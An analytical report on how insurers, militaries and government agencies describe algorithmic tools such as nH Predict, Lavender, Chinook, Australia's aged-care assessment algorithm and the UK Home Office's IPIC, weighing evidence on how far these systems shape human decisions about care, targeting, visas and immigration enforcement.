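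The evidence for the target is still mainly testimony from insiders. This testimony is more useful than a general complaint about pressure because it includes a number, and managers who hold staff to a number normally have to write it down somewhere. Several other publications repeat the allegation, but they do not corroborate it because they all rely on STAT's investigation. KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* summarizes STAT's article, and the Senate staff cite STAT on performance goals.

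Patients and their families allege, in a lawsuit named after the estate of Gene Lokken, that UnitedHealth disciplines or fires employees who depart from the tool's recommendations. UnitedHealth Group denied this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. A denial in a pleading shows the company's position but is not evidence of how its staff worked.

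KFF Health News reports that patients and care providers in several states have also noticed that coverage tends to end on the date the tool predicted. STAT's first article, excerpted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her case shows how a customer other than UnitedHealthcare used the forecast.

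When a patient's coverage ends on the date an AI system predicted, the prediction may have influenced the decision, or it may have accurately forecast when the patient would stop needing care. Patients who recover unusually slowly provide a better test. Their coverage should run well past the predicted date if physicians decide independently, so if it ends on that date anyway, the prediction is probably influencing the decision.

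### Whether the tool caused the rise in denials

The Senate staff found that UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of prior authorization requests for post-acute care (the care that follows a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, so the company had become stricter about post-acute care in particular. These figures come from the company's own data, so they are a reliable record of denials, but they are much weaker evidence about nH Predict.

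The figures cover only prior authorization. The Senate staff did not publish denial rates for continued stays, where the forecast of a patient's length of stay would seem to matter most. Most of the patients in the Lokken case complain that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying while they were already in a facility. According to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), Lokken's coverage ended after about 19 days and Darlene Buckner's after about eight days. Of the eight patients, only William Hull received no coverage for post-acute care.

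The company says the rise also occurred at facilities where naviHealth does not use the tool. The table gives UnitedHealthcare's prior authorization denial rates from the Senate report.

| Type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |

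Skilled nursing facilities had by far the largest relative increase, with a denial rate nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019. But the rates and request numbers together imply about 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019, around 40 percent of them for the other two types of facility. In March 2026, a federal court found that UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict at those two types. The court relied on Druga's declaration because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence against it, so new evidence could still change the finding. If the finding is right, something other than nH Predict must explain a large part of the increase.

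Humana, by comparison, has had a contract with naviHealth since 2017 that covers the tool under its earlier name, LiveSafe. Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was 7.1 percent in 2019 and 6.3 percent in 2022. The Senate staff did not establish how much Humana used the tool, but access to it did not necessarily lead to a surge in denials.

UnitedHealthcare's later figures also make it harder to blame nH Predict for most of the prior authorization denials for skilled nursing facilities. naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for prior authorization in May 2023. If the reports had been the main cause of the denials, the denial rate should have fallen afterward. It was 12.9 percent in June 2024, slightly higher than in 2022, according to federal inspectors' data cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). However, the 2024 figure covers only one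 month, and reviewers may have kept habits they formed while using the tool.

Managers can also raise denials without software. In 2021, Humana held training sessions that stressed the high cost of long-term acute care hospitals and gave reviewers ways to explain denials. Its denial rate for these hospitals rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022. The Senate staff found no evidence of how far Humana used automation to deny requests. The training may not have caused the whole increase, since Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic, but it shows that a company can accurately say a human decides without disclosing the instructions that person received.

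The Senate report's most direct evidence that software changed human decisions concerns a different UnitedHealthcare tool, an "auto authorization model" that the company tested in 2021. The model sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those it set aside for staff. According to meeting minutes, the tests produced faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The Senate staff note that the document shows clinicians who used the technology denying more requests, and does not show the model taking over denials from them.

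According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the software made some decisions more accurate. Either way, it changed the outcome for some patients, even though clinicians remained responsible for every denial. An insurer that said this model could only approve requests would be describing its permissions correctly but misleading people about its effect.

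### What successful appeals show

The plaintiffs also say that UnitedHealthcare reverses more than 80 percent of the prior authorization denials that patients appeal. Their widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate is also based only on appealed denials. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so these figures cannot be applied to all denials.

In 2022, Medicare Advantage patients appealed fewer than 10 percent of denied requests. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 90 of them, and the insurer reverses 80. Those reversals suggest that at least 8 percent of the denials were wrong. The other 920 denials could include no mistakes or hundreds. The Hospitalist gives a far lower appeal rate, 0.2 percent of policyholders, which would leave even more denials unchecked.

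A sample of all denials gives a better estimate. Federal inspectors examined requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019 and concluded that 13 percent met Medicare's rules, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That figure covers many insurers and types of care, so it is not an error rate for UnitedHealthcare or nH Predict, but it shows how different the estimate can be when someone also checks denials that patients did not appeal.

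In the inspectors' June 2024 data, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of the appealed denials for admission to skilled nursing facilities. NaviHealth had stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization more than a year earlier, so this cannot be the tool's error rate. It is better evidence about the human review. If physicians had examined each request individually, as the company says, it is hard to see why the company reversed nearly every denial that a patient challenged.

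Missing information could be part of the explanation. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed how to collect enough clinical information at the start for staff to make "the correct decision early in the process". Its members also wanted to use machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. The discussion suggests that some reviewers were deciding with incomplete files, and that appeals succeeded once the missing records arrived. Those reviewers may have been conscientious and had full authority to approve the request, but they lacked the information they needed to do so.

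### What the Lokken case could settle

The lawsuit is unusual because the company promised human decisions in its contract. UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed the contract claims to continue. The court will therefore have to consider whether the company kept that promise.

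In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing, the plaintiffs describe nH Predict as "the primary deciding factor" in how much care patients receive and allege that nurses and physicians have to follow it exactly. UnitedHealth answers that physicians made the decisions, "not AI". Both accounts could be partly true, because a physician may have signed every denial after a coordinator, trying to meet a target, chose which cases to refer.

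For that reason, a ruling on the contract might not settle how much the tool mattered. If the court decides that a physician's signature is enough to keep the promise, UnitedHealth could win even if the forecasts strongly influenced who lost coverage. If the court asks whether physicians exercised independent judgment, it will have to examine their working conditions.

UnitedHealth must now hand over many of the records needed for that. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it "to supplant physician decision-making". The company must also produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for care coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about post-acute care. If managers enforced a 1 percent target, those records should show some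 sign of it. Becker's reports that UnitedHealth must also name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, which would let the plaintiffs question people about specific cases.

The court refused to order the release of the tool's source code, data and rules, which will make it harder to find out whether the forecasts were accurate. The refusal matters less for finding out whether staff could depart from the forecasts, because referral records, review dates and staff evaluations would show that.

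In this order, the court decided only what the company must disclose, not whether the company did anything wrong. It expressly left for later whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It mentioned the Senate staff's finding that denials more than doubled, but only to explain why certain documents were relevant.

The case has moved slowly since then. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defense against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The plaintiffs objected that the request came more than a year late. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the request on September 1 and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to September 18,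 includes no ruling on the merits. The plaintiffs had earlier proposed that the case be ready for trial in September 2027, but UnitedHealth maintains that no trial is appropriate.

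## Saying that the system is only a database, a spreadsheet or a set of rules

Some deployers play down a system by calling it a database, a spreadsheet or a set of rules, or by saying that it is not AI. Such descriptions of what the system is made of are often true, but they leave out how its output affects people.

Suppose a housing office keeps 500 applications in a spreadsheet. A formula gives each applicant points for income, family size and time on the waiting list, and staff interview the 50 people with the most points. Even though the software is only a spreadsheet, its formula determines the outcome for the other 450 applicants.

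Three questions help establish the functional role of such a system. The first is whether it ranks or labels people, as the housing formula does. The second is whether anything happens automatically. In this office, staff send the invitations, but they could have the software email a refusal to everyone below 50th place. The third is what staff cannot do inside the system. If the office has locked the points column, an official who learns that a family is about to lose its home may be unable to move that family up the list.

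Knowing what technology a system uses is still useful. People can read written rules and compare them with the law, which is much harder to do with a large neural network. An agency is entitled to correct a newspaper that wrongly reports that the agency uses AI. The label can also have legal effects, since the EU's AI Act covers only what it defines as AI, and California's inventory law excludes databases. But someone who wants to know how much a system changes decisions needs other facts.

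### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza for assassination. They relied on anonymous accounts from intelligence officers, which they shared with the Guardian. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the accounts, reported that the officers described a list of about 37,000 names and software that scored people from 1 to 100.

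The reporter, Yuval Abraham, wrote that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the software had selected someone. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes a passage in which one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". That source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, only to check that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks.

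The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account, writing to the Guardian that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The IDF said Lavender was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack, and that IDF directives required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful.

A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, still calls Lavender a "general-purpose database". According to the statement, before a strike an analyst identifies the target, an authorized intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander assesses the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians, then decides whether to attack.

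This dispute is partly about words. A database can contain a score for each person, and a list of people who are not confirmed operatives can still be a list of suspects. In its longer statement, the IDF also denies that its tools select targets "autonomously". That could be true even if people approved the software's choices after a few seconds, which was the officers' main complaint.

The two sides disagree about the facts as well as about what counts as a database. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. The officers described software that did that. If they were talking about the same software, one of these accounts is wrong.

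The IDF says more about another tool, Habsora. It says Habsora picks out physical objects, not people, that are more likely to have a military connection, and suggests that analysts research them. The IDF does not say that Lavender makes such suggestions. But Democracy Now! reports that a second system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on Lavender's list so that the military could target them at home. If that is right, an entry in the database could have consequences that it would not have if analysts only looked things up there.

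The evidence here is anonymous officers' testimony against the IDF's denial, which is much weaker than an audit. The IDF's statements mostly describe what its procedures require, and they could be true even if officers ignored those procedures under pressure. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the opposing accounts and mentions that critics have called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine", a label that is no more informative about the software than "simply a database".

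Fairly ordinary facts would settle the matter, such as whether the database has a score field, what score put someone on a list, and how many names analysts rejected. The IDF has a military reason to keep these facts secret, but while it does, its description remains unchecked.

### Chinook

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses a tool called Chinook to process applications from temporary residents, such as visitors. In a briefing for a parliamentary committee, *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), the department describes Chinook as based on Microsoft Excel. The tool brings together information that officers would otherwise have to read on several screens of the main case system. The department says that Chinook uses no AI, contains no decision-making algorithms and does not recommend decisions.

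There is no good reason to doubt that Chinook is a spreadsheet tool, but it also lets officers enter "indicators", which alert other officers to a trend or a particular concern, and keywords for favorable considerations, such as a wedding or a conference that calls for faster processing. The department stresses that experienced officers, not Chinook, create these. That affects who is responsible for a label, but the label can still influence another officer's decision about an applicant. The department keeps the keywords secret because publishing some of them could help people commit fraud. This concern is reasonable, but the secrecy also means that applicants cannot respond to a keyword that counted against them.

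The department also says that officers using Chinook review applications as thoroughly as before. Its evidence on performance is a study of a sample of overseas offices in December 2020, which found an efficiency gain of 18 to 30 percent. According to the department, officers spent less time waiting for slow systems and could review each application more quickly.

As with UnitedHealthcare's software for finding evidence in a file, the time saved does not show whether the review got worse. Officers may also have opened fewer of an applicant's documents, which a study of speed would not show.

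Existing statistics would not help much either, because the department does not track the use of indicators and keywords across its offices. Chinook stores no client data, so it keeps no copy of what an officer saw, and officers have to record their decisions in the main case system. The notes in that system should include any indicator on an application, or say "N/A" if there was none, so an auditor with access could compare refusal rates for applications with and without indicators. A higher rate among those with indicators would not prove that the indicators caused refusals, because officers presumably add them to applications that already look weaker.

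For similar reasons, a rise in refusals after the department introduced Chinook would not show that Chinook caused it. The applicants or the instructions to officers may have changed. The department was also introducing other software. It first used a set of models to sort visitor visa applications for China and India, then extended them to the rest of the world in January 2022, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). Someone who only compared refusals before and after Chinook could mistake the effects of those models for effects of Chinook.

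The courts have not filled this gap. In its 2024 briefing, the department complained that several Federal Court decisions had linked Chinook to AI despite the department's public statements. The briefing also cited Haghshenas, in which, by the department's account, the court held that an officer's use of Chinook was irrelevant and that the question was whether the decision was reasonable. On this view, treating the use of Chinook as relevant would put process above substance.

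This approach helps applicants because they can win by showing that a refusal was unreasonable, without having to prove anything about the software. But it also means a judge may never need to find out what the software did. The written reasons for a refusal can be reasonable even if the officer would have approved the same application without an indicator on it.

In February 2026 the department was still telling its minister that Chinook was a "processing aid" and that media coverage had wrongly described it as AI. In the same note, the department said it "does not use intelligent automation", which it defined as automation that uses AI for learning and decision-making. Yet it also described a tool that uses machine learning to find risk patterns in past cases, so that the department can select new applications for further checks. The two statements are consistent only if selecting an application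 for checks doesn't count as a decision. If an applicant's file passes through both tools, saying that Chinook is not AI doesn't tell the applicant that the other tool uses machine learning.

The department says it carries out impact assessments for all automated systems that support officers' decisions, whether or not they use AI. By that standard, saying that Chinook does not use AI would not exempt it. The department agreed to produce an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for Chinook after recommendations from the parliamentary committee. The February 2024 briefing still gave fall 2023 as the expected completion date.

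### Robodebt and the aged care algorithm

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices without human involvement in individual cases, as the policy researcher Laura Davy points out in Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. Calling the scheme a set of rules would have been correct, but it would have omitted this important fact and given a welfare recipient no information about the risk of a false debt.

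The royal commission on Robodebt made recommendations that apply to written rules as much as to AI. It called for a way to seek review of automated decisions, explanations in plain language, public access to the business rules and algorithms, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, found that the health department had not complied with these recommendations in running a newer system, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

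The newer system is the Integrated Assessment Tool. Since November 2025 it has determined how much funding older Australians get for home care under the Support at Home program. An assessor interviews the person and enters information about mobility, cognition and daily living. The tool turns the answers into scores and sorts the person into one of eight funding classifications. The health department insists that this is a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not AI, according to HelloCare (2025), a trade publication. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* also calls it a "rules-based algorithm".

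Davy thinks the comparison with Robodebt doesn't quite work, because an assessor still meets each applicant. But the assessor has little control over the result. HelloCare reports that guidance from May 2025 had allowed assessors to accept or adjust the result. Internal papers show that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing narrowed this power just before the program began (*Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool*, 2026, released under freedom of information law). In talking points for calls to assessment organizations, officials wrote that for ongoing home support the result "must be accepted by the assessor".

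Assessors can still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of home support. The software prompts assessors for a reason when they override a result, and the department planned to monitor overrides as part of managing its contracts with assessment organizations. Those contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the audit office, so the organizations have a strong incentive to keep their staff within the guidance. The department said, however, that it would take a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

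Officially, the staff who approve assessments, called "assessment delegates", still decide on classification levels, according to an internal email from October 2025. But as the department reads the rules, delegates can approve only the level that the tool has produced, so their review is nominal for ongoing home support, however long they spend on a file. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) more accurately describes the tool as a system "designed to make decisions" about people's needs and eligibility.

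The department's best reply is that assessors exercise clinical judgment when they fill in the tool, which includes 11 clinically validated tests. Their judgment can influence the result, because an assessor who notices that someone is confused can record it, and the answer may change the classification. But if the assessor has answered every question correctly and the result still looks too low, the assessor can't properly do anything more. The applicant has to ask the department to reconsider within 28 days. Assessors might also start adjusting their answers to get the result they think is right, which would distort the data the department uses to monitor the algorithm.

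The description "rule-based" is also incomplete. In another internal email, an official whose name the department redacted wrote that the algorithm has three layers. The Aged Care Rules set out the first two, but not the "regression equations" in the third, which adjust for factors that complicate a person's care. A regression equation is a formula whose weights are fitted to data, and the department says it built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments. Once the weights are fixed, the software applies them like any other rule, so "rule-based" is defensible. But applicants could not work out their own classification from the published rules.

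The same official argued that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. A year later, the Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". Both could be right, because a formula that is simple to explain is still a black box to people who cannot see it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on October 6, 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce results.

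The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had also been warned about the limits of its early evidence. Taylor Fry, a consultancy it hired to review the data from a three-month trial in 2023, mainly considered whether the data could support a system that worked alongside funding assessments and did not determine funding directly. Taylor Fry wrote that the scope of its review did not include whether the system could perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It also noted that assessors had made very little use of the cognition tests in the first half of the trial.

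The department told the Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The main complaint about the results concerns cognition. According to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, the algorithm gives too much weight to physical independence in its first phase. For example, a person with dementia may be able to shower without physical help but need supervision to do it safely. The algorithm may direct that person toward a low funding level before it takes dementia into account.

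This criticism of the design is plausible, but the Inspector-General bases her claim of inappropriate outcomes on media coverage and accounts she has heard, and no error rate exists to confirm it. The Ombudsman established that assessors have no legal authority to replace the tool's decisions and that the department had administered the system unreasonably, but did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. By late March 2026 about 800 people had requested reviews of their assessments, according to Open Forum, but as with UnitedHealthcare's appeals, the people who complain are not a fair sample.

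There is a serious argument for restricting overrides. Aged care money is limited, and if assessors can change results freely, two people with the same needs may get different funding because one had a more generous assessor. The responsible minister, Sam Rae, has defended the reforms by saying that the previous system incorrectly allocated A$4 billion. But a government that accepts this argument is letting the algorithm decide, so it should be willing to say so publicly and to test the algorithm as strictly as it would test anything else with that much power. The department openly published the limits on overrides in its assessment manual, so its statement that the system is "not AI" is not evidence that it was trying to hide them.

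The government plans to relax the restriction. In July 2026 Rae announced that assessment organizations would be able to refer cases to the head of the department when the tool has not captured a person's needs. The government expects reviews for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. The Inspector-General considers the plan well short of a human override, because the assessor who met the applicant still could not change the result.

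The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this, EconoTimes reports. The Senate had already passed a private member's bill in July to return these decisions to human assessors. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called in November for immediate legislation to allow overrides. An independent review of the algorithms should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

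### eCAT and the reasons an examiner can record

Software can also let staff choose the outcome but limit the reasons they can give for it, as eCAT does for US disability examiners. eCAT keeps the five steps that the regulations set out for evaluating a claim, but it controls the order in which examiners consider the evidence, the options they see at each stage and the fields they have to complete.

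According to Talbert, the agency configured version 9.0 to stop examiners from inadvertently relying on Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00, but did not amend the regulation. A lawyer who read only the regulation would not have known about the change.

Talbert considers ICE's removal of the "release" recommendation a stronger example than the eCAT update, because ICE eliminated a possible recommendation, whereas the update blocked a line of reasoning. An examiner may be able to reach the same result through different reasoning, so the update's effect on claimants could be small. Talbert argues that such design choices affect outcomes, but gives no count of claims decided differently because of the update.

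Every official form organizes people's reasoning to some extent, and US law does not require agencies to consult the public on rules about their own procedure. Talbert therefore proposes a narrow test for when a design choice may need public consultation. Officials must be required to use the system in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests. The design must limit reasoning that the law permits, across many cases. The system's output must also become part of the record that courts review. Minor changes to a screen would not meet this test.

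For systems that do meet it, Talbert wants agencies to disclose which paths the software blocks and the order in which it presents the steps, but not the source code. This would cost little compared with auditing every claim.

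## Saying that the system only sorts or prioritizes cases

An organization that says its software only sorts cases is claiming that the software runs before the decision and that people then decide for themselves. Both claims can be true, but the sorting still affects who faces a decision at all, because few agencies have enough staff to examine every case equally.

In the earlier housing office example, the formula determined the outcome for the 450 applicants whom staff never interviewed. If staff had interviewed all 500 applicants, the ranking would have affected only how long they waited.

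Sorting can also affect which staff review a case, how closely they look and what they expect to find. A visa office might give low-risk applications to a junior officer with a short checklist and high-risk ones to an experienced officer who phones the applicant's employer. The experienced officer also knows the software flagged the file, so an ordinary gap in a bank statement may look like an attempt to hide something.

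### Equal wrongdoing, unequal findings

Suppose a benefits agency pays 10,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and 5 percent of each group are committing fraud. The agency can carry out 2,000 checks a year, and a check always detects fraud. Its software wrongly rates group A as riskier, so the agency checks 1,600 people from group A and 400 from group B, picking them at random within each group.

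| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People receiving benefits | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People committing fraud | 500 | 500 |
| People checked | 1,600 | 400 |
| Fraud found | 80 | 20 |
| Honest people checked | 1,520 | 380 |

The agency could truthfully report that 80 percent of the fraud it found was in group A, although the two groups are equally honest. Anyone who also knew how many checks each group received could see that they are equally honest, because 5 percent of the checks in each group found fraud. If the agency updates its software using only the number of frauds found, group A will look four times as risky as group B, and the software may direct even more checks at group A.

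Comparing results per check can also mislead if some checks are more thorough than others. Suppose staff spend a day on each person from group A but an hour on each person from group B, and the shorter check misses half the fraud. Staff then find only 10 cases in group B, or 2.5 percent of the people they checked, and group A looks twice as dishonest. To learn the true rates, the agency would have to check a random sample from each group equally thoroughly.

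A check can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. In November 2026 the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, reprimanded the Home Office, the country's interior ministry, over a border watch list system called Helios. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), inaccurate records led officers to wrongly detain people for extra checks. Staff could not correct records themselves, and in the system's first ten days they sent 87 correction requests to a team that no longer had the power to make the changes. Statistics on refusals would not show this harm when travelers were held and then let in.

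Still, an agency that can't examine every case has to choose an order. Without software, staff choose by hand and may pick the easiest files. Sorting can also help the people it covers, as in the American child protection trial, where injuries fell after teams gained access to a risk score. But an agency that sorts cases with software needs to know how the sorting affects people.

### What IPIC recommends

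The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in its enforcement work against people who may have no right to stay in the UK. It began testing the tool in 2016. Most of what the public knows about it comes from freedom of information requests by campaigners and lawyers. Privacy International, a London-based rights group, brings the released documents together in its complaint, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025).

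Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* is one side's argument, but it draws heavily on the Home Office's own manuals. Readers can check much of it because it includes copies of those manuals, though many are heavily redacted. It omits two annexes (a law firm's analysis of its clients' files and a Home Office letter about one person's tag), so the public cannot check the claims that depend on them.

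IPIC applies "business rules", written conditions that include or exclude people, and does not learn from data. It can use a person's immigration history, criminal record, associations, health markers and electronic monitoring data. Different sets of rules help staff prepare removals, trace people who have absconded, or find people who could report to the authorities digitally.

One set of rules applies to people who must report regularly to the Home Office as a condition of immigration bail. In a response to the immigration inspectorate, the department listed "detention on reporting" among the actions these rules covered. It wrote that IPIC would "push cases into the relevant reporting centre at the optimum time". Staff may therefore already have a recommendation to detain someone who arrives for a routine appointment. An official still decides whether to detain that person, but the recommendation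 affects which visitors the official considers detaining.

Another set selects people whose details the Home Office can share with other public bodies. The health service might then charge a person for past treatment, or the benefits department might stop payments. The official who makes that decision may never have heard of IPIC.

This use has had more safeguards than most. According to the inspectorate's 2021 report, managers said that staff sampled 100 cases a month to see whether the rules were working. Staff also manually checked each matched case before another department considered a sanction. The Home Office had suspended these sanctions for three months in 2018, after the Windrush scandal, in which the government wrongly treated long-settled Commonwealth migrants as illegal immigrants. By January 2020 it was limiting bulk data sharing to people born after January 1, 1989, which protected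 everyone born earlier, whatever a caseworker might have thought of their files.

### The Home Office's description and its own assessment

In 2024 the Home Office told the regulator, the ICO, that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool" and that "no profiling is used". It said that staff could reject any recommendation and that the department set no targets for accepting them. Accepting a recommendation did not carry out the action, because staff still had to enter it in the main casework system. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), issued that November, accepted this description.

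The ruling is weaker evidence than it looks. Privacy International had asked for documents, and the regulator had to decide only whether the Home Office could withhold parts of them. It ruled that the Home Office could, because publishing those parts would be likely to help people evade immigration controls. It said Privacy International's data protection arguments were not directly relevant to that question. The regulator had read the withheld passages, which strengthens the ruling as evidence, but it largely repeated the Home Office's description of the system and did not test that description against the legal definition of profiling.

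The Home Office had described the tool differently in its data protection impact assessment of March 2023. According to Privacy International, the department accepted that IPIC involves profiling that could have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It also accepted that the tool uses scoring, but said the scores do not predict future behavior. Part of this passage is redacted, and the missing text might qualify the admission about profiling, but that admission is still hard to reconcile with the statement that "no profiling is used".

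The contradiction may come from a misunderstanding. The department said in the same sentence that IPIC "is not trained", and its officials may have assumed that only machine learning can profile people. Under data protection law, a program that follows written rules can also profile people. Nothing released so far shows that anyone at the Home Office knew the statement was wrong.

The department also told the regulator that IPIC only recommends which cases caseworkers should prioritize. But according to the department's background explanation in the same ruling, each rule recommends which immigration action to consider next. The Home Office's contract with BJSS, a technology company that worked on IPIC, lists "recommending interventions" and "prioritising interventions" as separate functions. It defines interventions as tasks that staff can perform against someone "to facilitate removal from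 the UK". So IPIC proposes actions to caseworkers as well as prioritizing cases.

The department's own argument against releasing more documents implies that ranking cases helps determine who faces enforcement. It said people could use the documents to make their cases "extremely low priority, thereby effectively evading lawful enforcement action".

### What the campaigners concede

Privacy International had asked whether the Home Office used IPIC for visa applications, permission to stay, removal directions, bail or bail conditions. The department answered no to each. But in October 2024, Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reported that the tool made recommendations about bail conditions and deportations.

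After studying the manuals more closely, the group conceded in its complaint that IPIC does not, strictly speaking, make removal decisions, set bail conditions or decide applications. The distinction can be narrow, as with digital reporting. The bail condition requires a person to report to the Home Office, and IPIC recommends whether they should do so digitally, which is a way of carrying out the condition rather than a condition itself.

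This concession supports the department's answer and makes the group's other claims more credible, because the group corrected itself even though doing so weakened its case. But the answer was incomplete. The Home Office told the regulator that "many processes" fell outside the list in the question, and that it had been right to consider only what the group had asked. It still would not say exactly which enforcement actions the tool recommends, so people could not learn what staff used IPIC for, only what it was not for.

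### How caseworkers accept or reject a recommendation

A caseworker who opens a recommendation in IPIC sees tabs with information such as the person's family status, vulnerabilities and barriers to removal. The caseworker can accept the recommendation without giving a reason, but has to choose a reason from a menu to reject it. In the version for preparing removals, the menu includes "reason not listed", and a written explanation is optional.

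Privacy International calls this a "design nudge" toward acceptance. It probably is one, but choosing a reason from a menu takes only a few seconds, which is much less work than California's parole agents must do to justify departing from their software. The reasons also help the Home Office find faulty rules and data.

Several versions of IPIC also give caseworkers five days to change an acceptance but 20 days to change a rejection. Suppose a lawyer sends new medical evidence eight days after the caseworker's choice. In IPIC, the caseworker can still change a rejection to an acceptance, but can no longer change an acceptance to a rejection. This makes it easier to correct a choice that favored the migrant than one that went against them, though removal is not inevitable, because staff might still stop the action in the main casework system.

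In its data-sharing manual, the Home Office tells managers to inform the team responsible for the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". This could be ordinary quality control, since many rejections may mean that a rule is wrong. But caseworkers might also take it as a warning not to reject too often, even though the department says it has no targets.

The department's evaluation of IPIC recorded an "increased accepted rate" compared with its earlier way of working. Privacy International treats this as a sign that staff may be approving recommendations without much thought, but it could equally mean that the tool suggests more suitable cases. Someone could check by reviewing a sample of the cases in which staff accepted the recommendation, without seeing what the tool had proposed. The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for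 rejecting a recommendation, so it is hard to learn from the rejections why they disagreed with the tool.

A lawful decision to detain someone involves weighing how soon removal is likely, what risk the person poses and how vulnerable they are. The IPIC manuals list the databases caseworkers should check, but Privacy International found no guidance in them on how to weigh these factors. The Home Office has separate guidance on detaining vulnerable people, so the gap in the manuals does not prove that staff ignored the factors.

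Reviewing each file, even perfectly, does not check how the files were selected. In the version for preparing removals, a "get next" function sets the order in which caseworkers see cases, using filters that include age and nationality. The department's equality assessment refers to using filters to find people for charter flights. Filtering by nationality makes sense for this, because a flight to one country mostly carries that country's citizens. But two people with the same immigration history can then face removal at very different times. A caseworker who judges every file fairly cannot correct this, because the other person's file never comes up.

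### The ankle tag review tool

The Home Office must electronically monitor people on immigration bail who are liable to deportation, unless monitoring would be impractical or breach their human rights. Every three months it reviews whether each person's monitoring is still appropriate. In November 2022 caseworkers began using the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which sorts the people under review into "red" and "green" cases.

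A caseworker enters a person's reference number, and the tool fills in details such as the length of their sentence. It also generates a harm score that places the person in one of five tiers. The caseworker then adds information about health problems, missed appointments and failures to charge the tag. The tool recommends keeping the ankle tag if the result is red, and switching to a handheld device if it is green. The handheld device also tracks the person's location around the clock and requires them to scan their fingerprints several times a day.

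The tool could not recommend ending monitoring. The training materials told caseworkers to consider whether someone still needed monitoring, but the released review forms cover only keeping the ankle tag, moving to the handheld device and staying on it. A caseworker who thought monitoring should end therefore had no ready-made form to complete.

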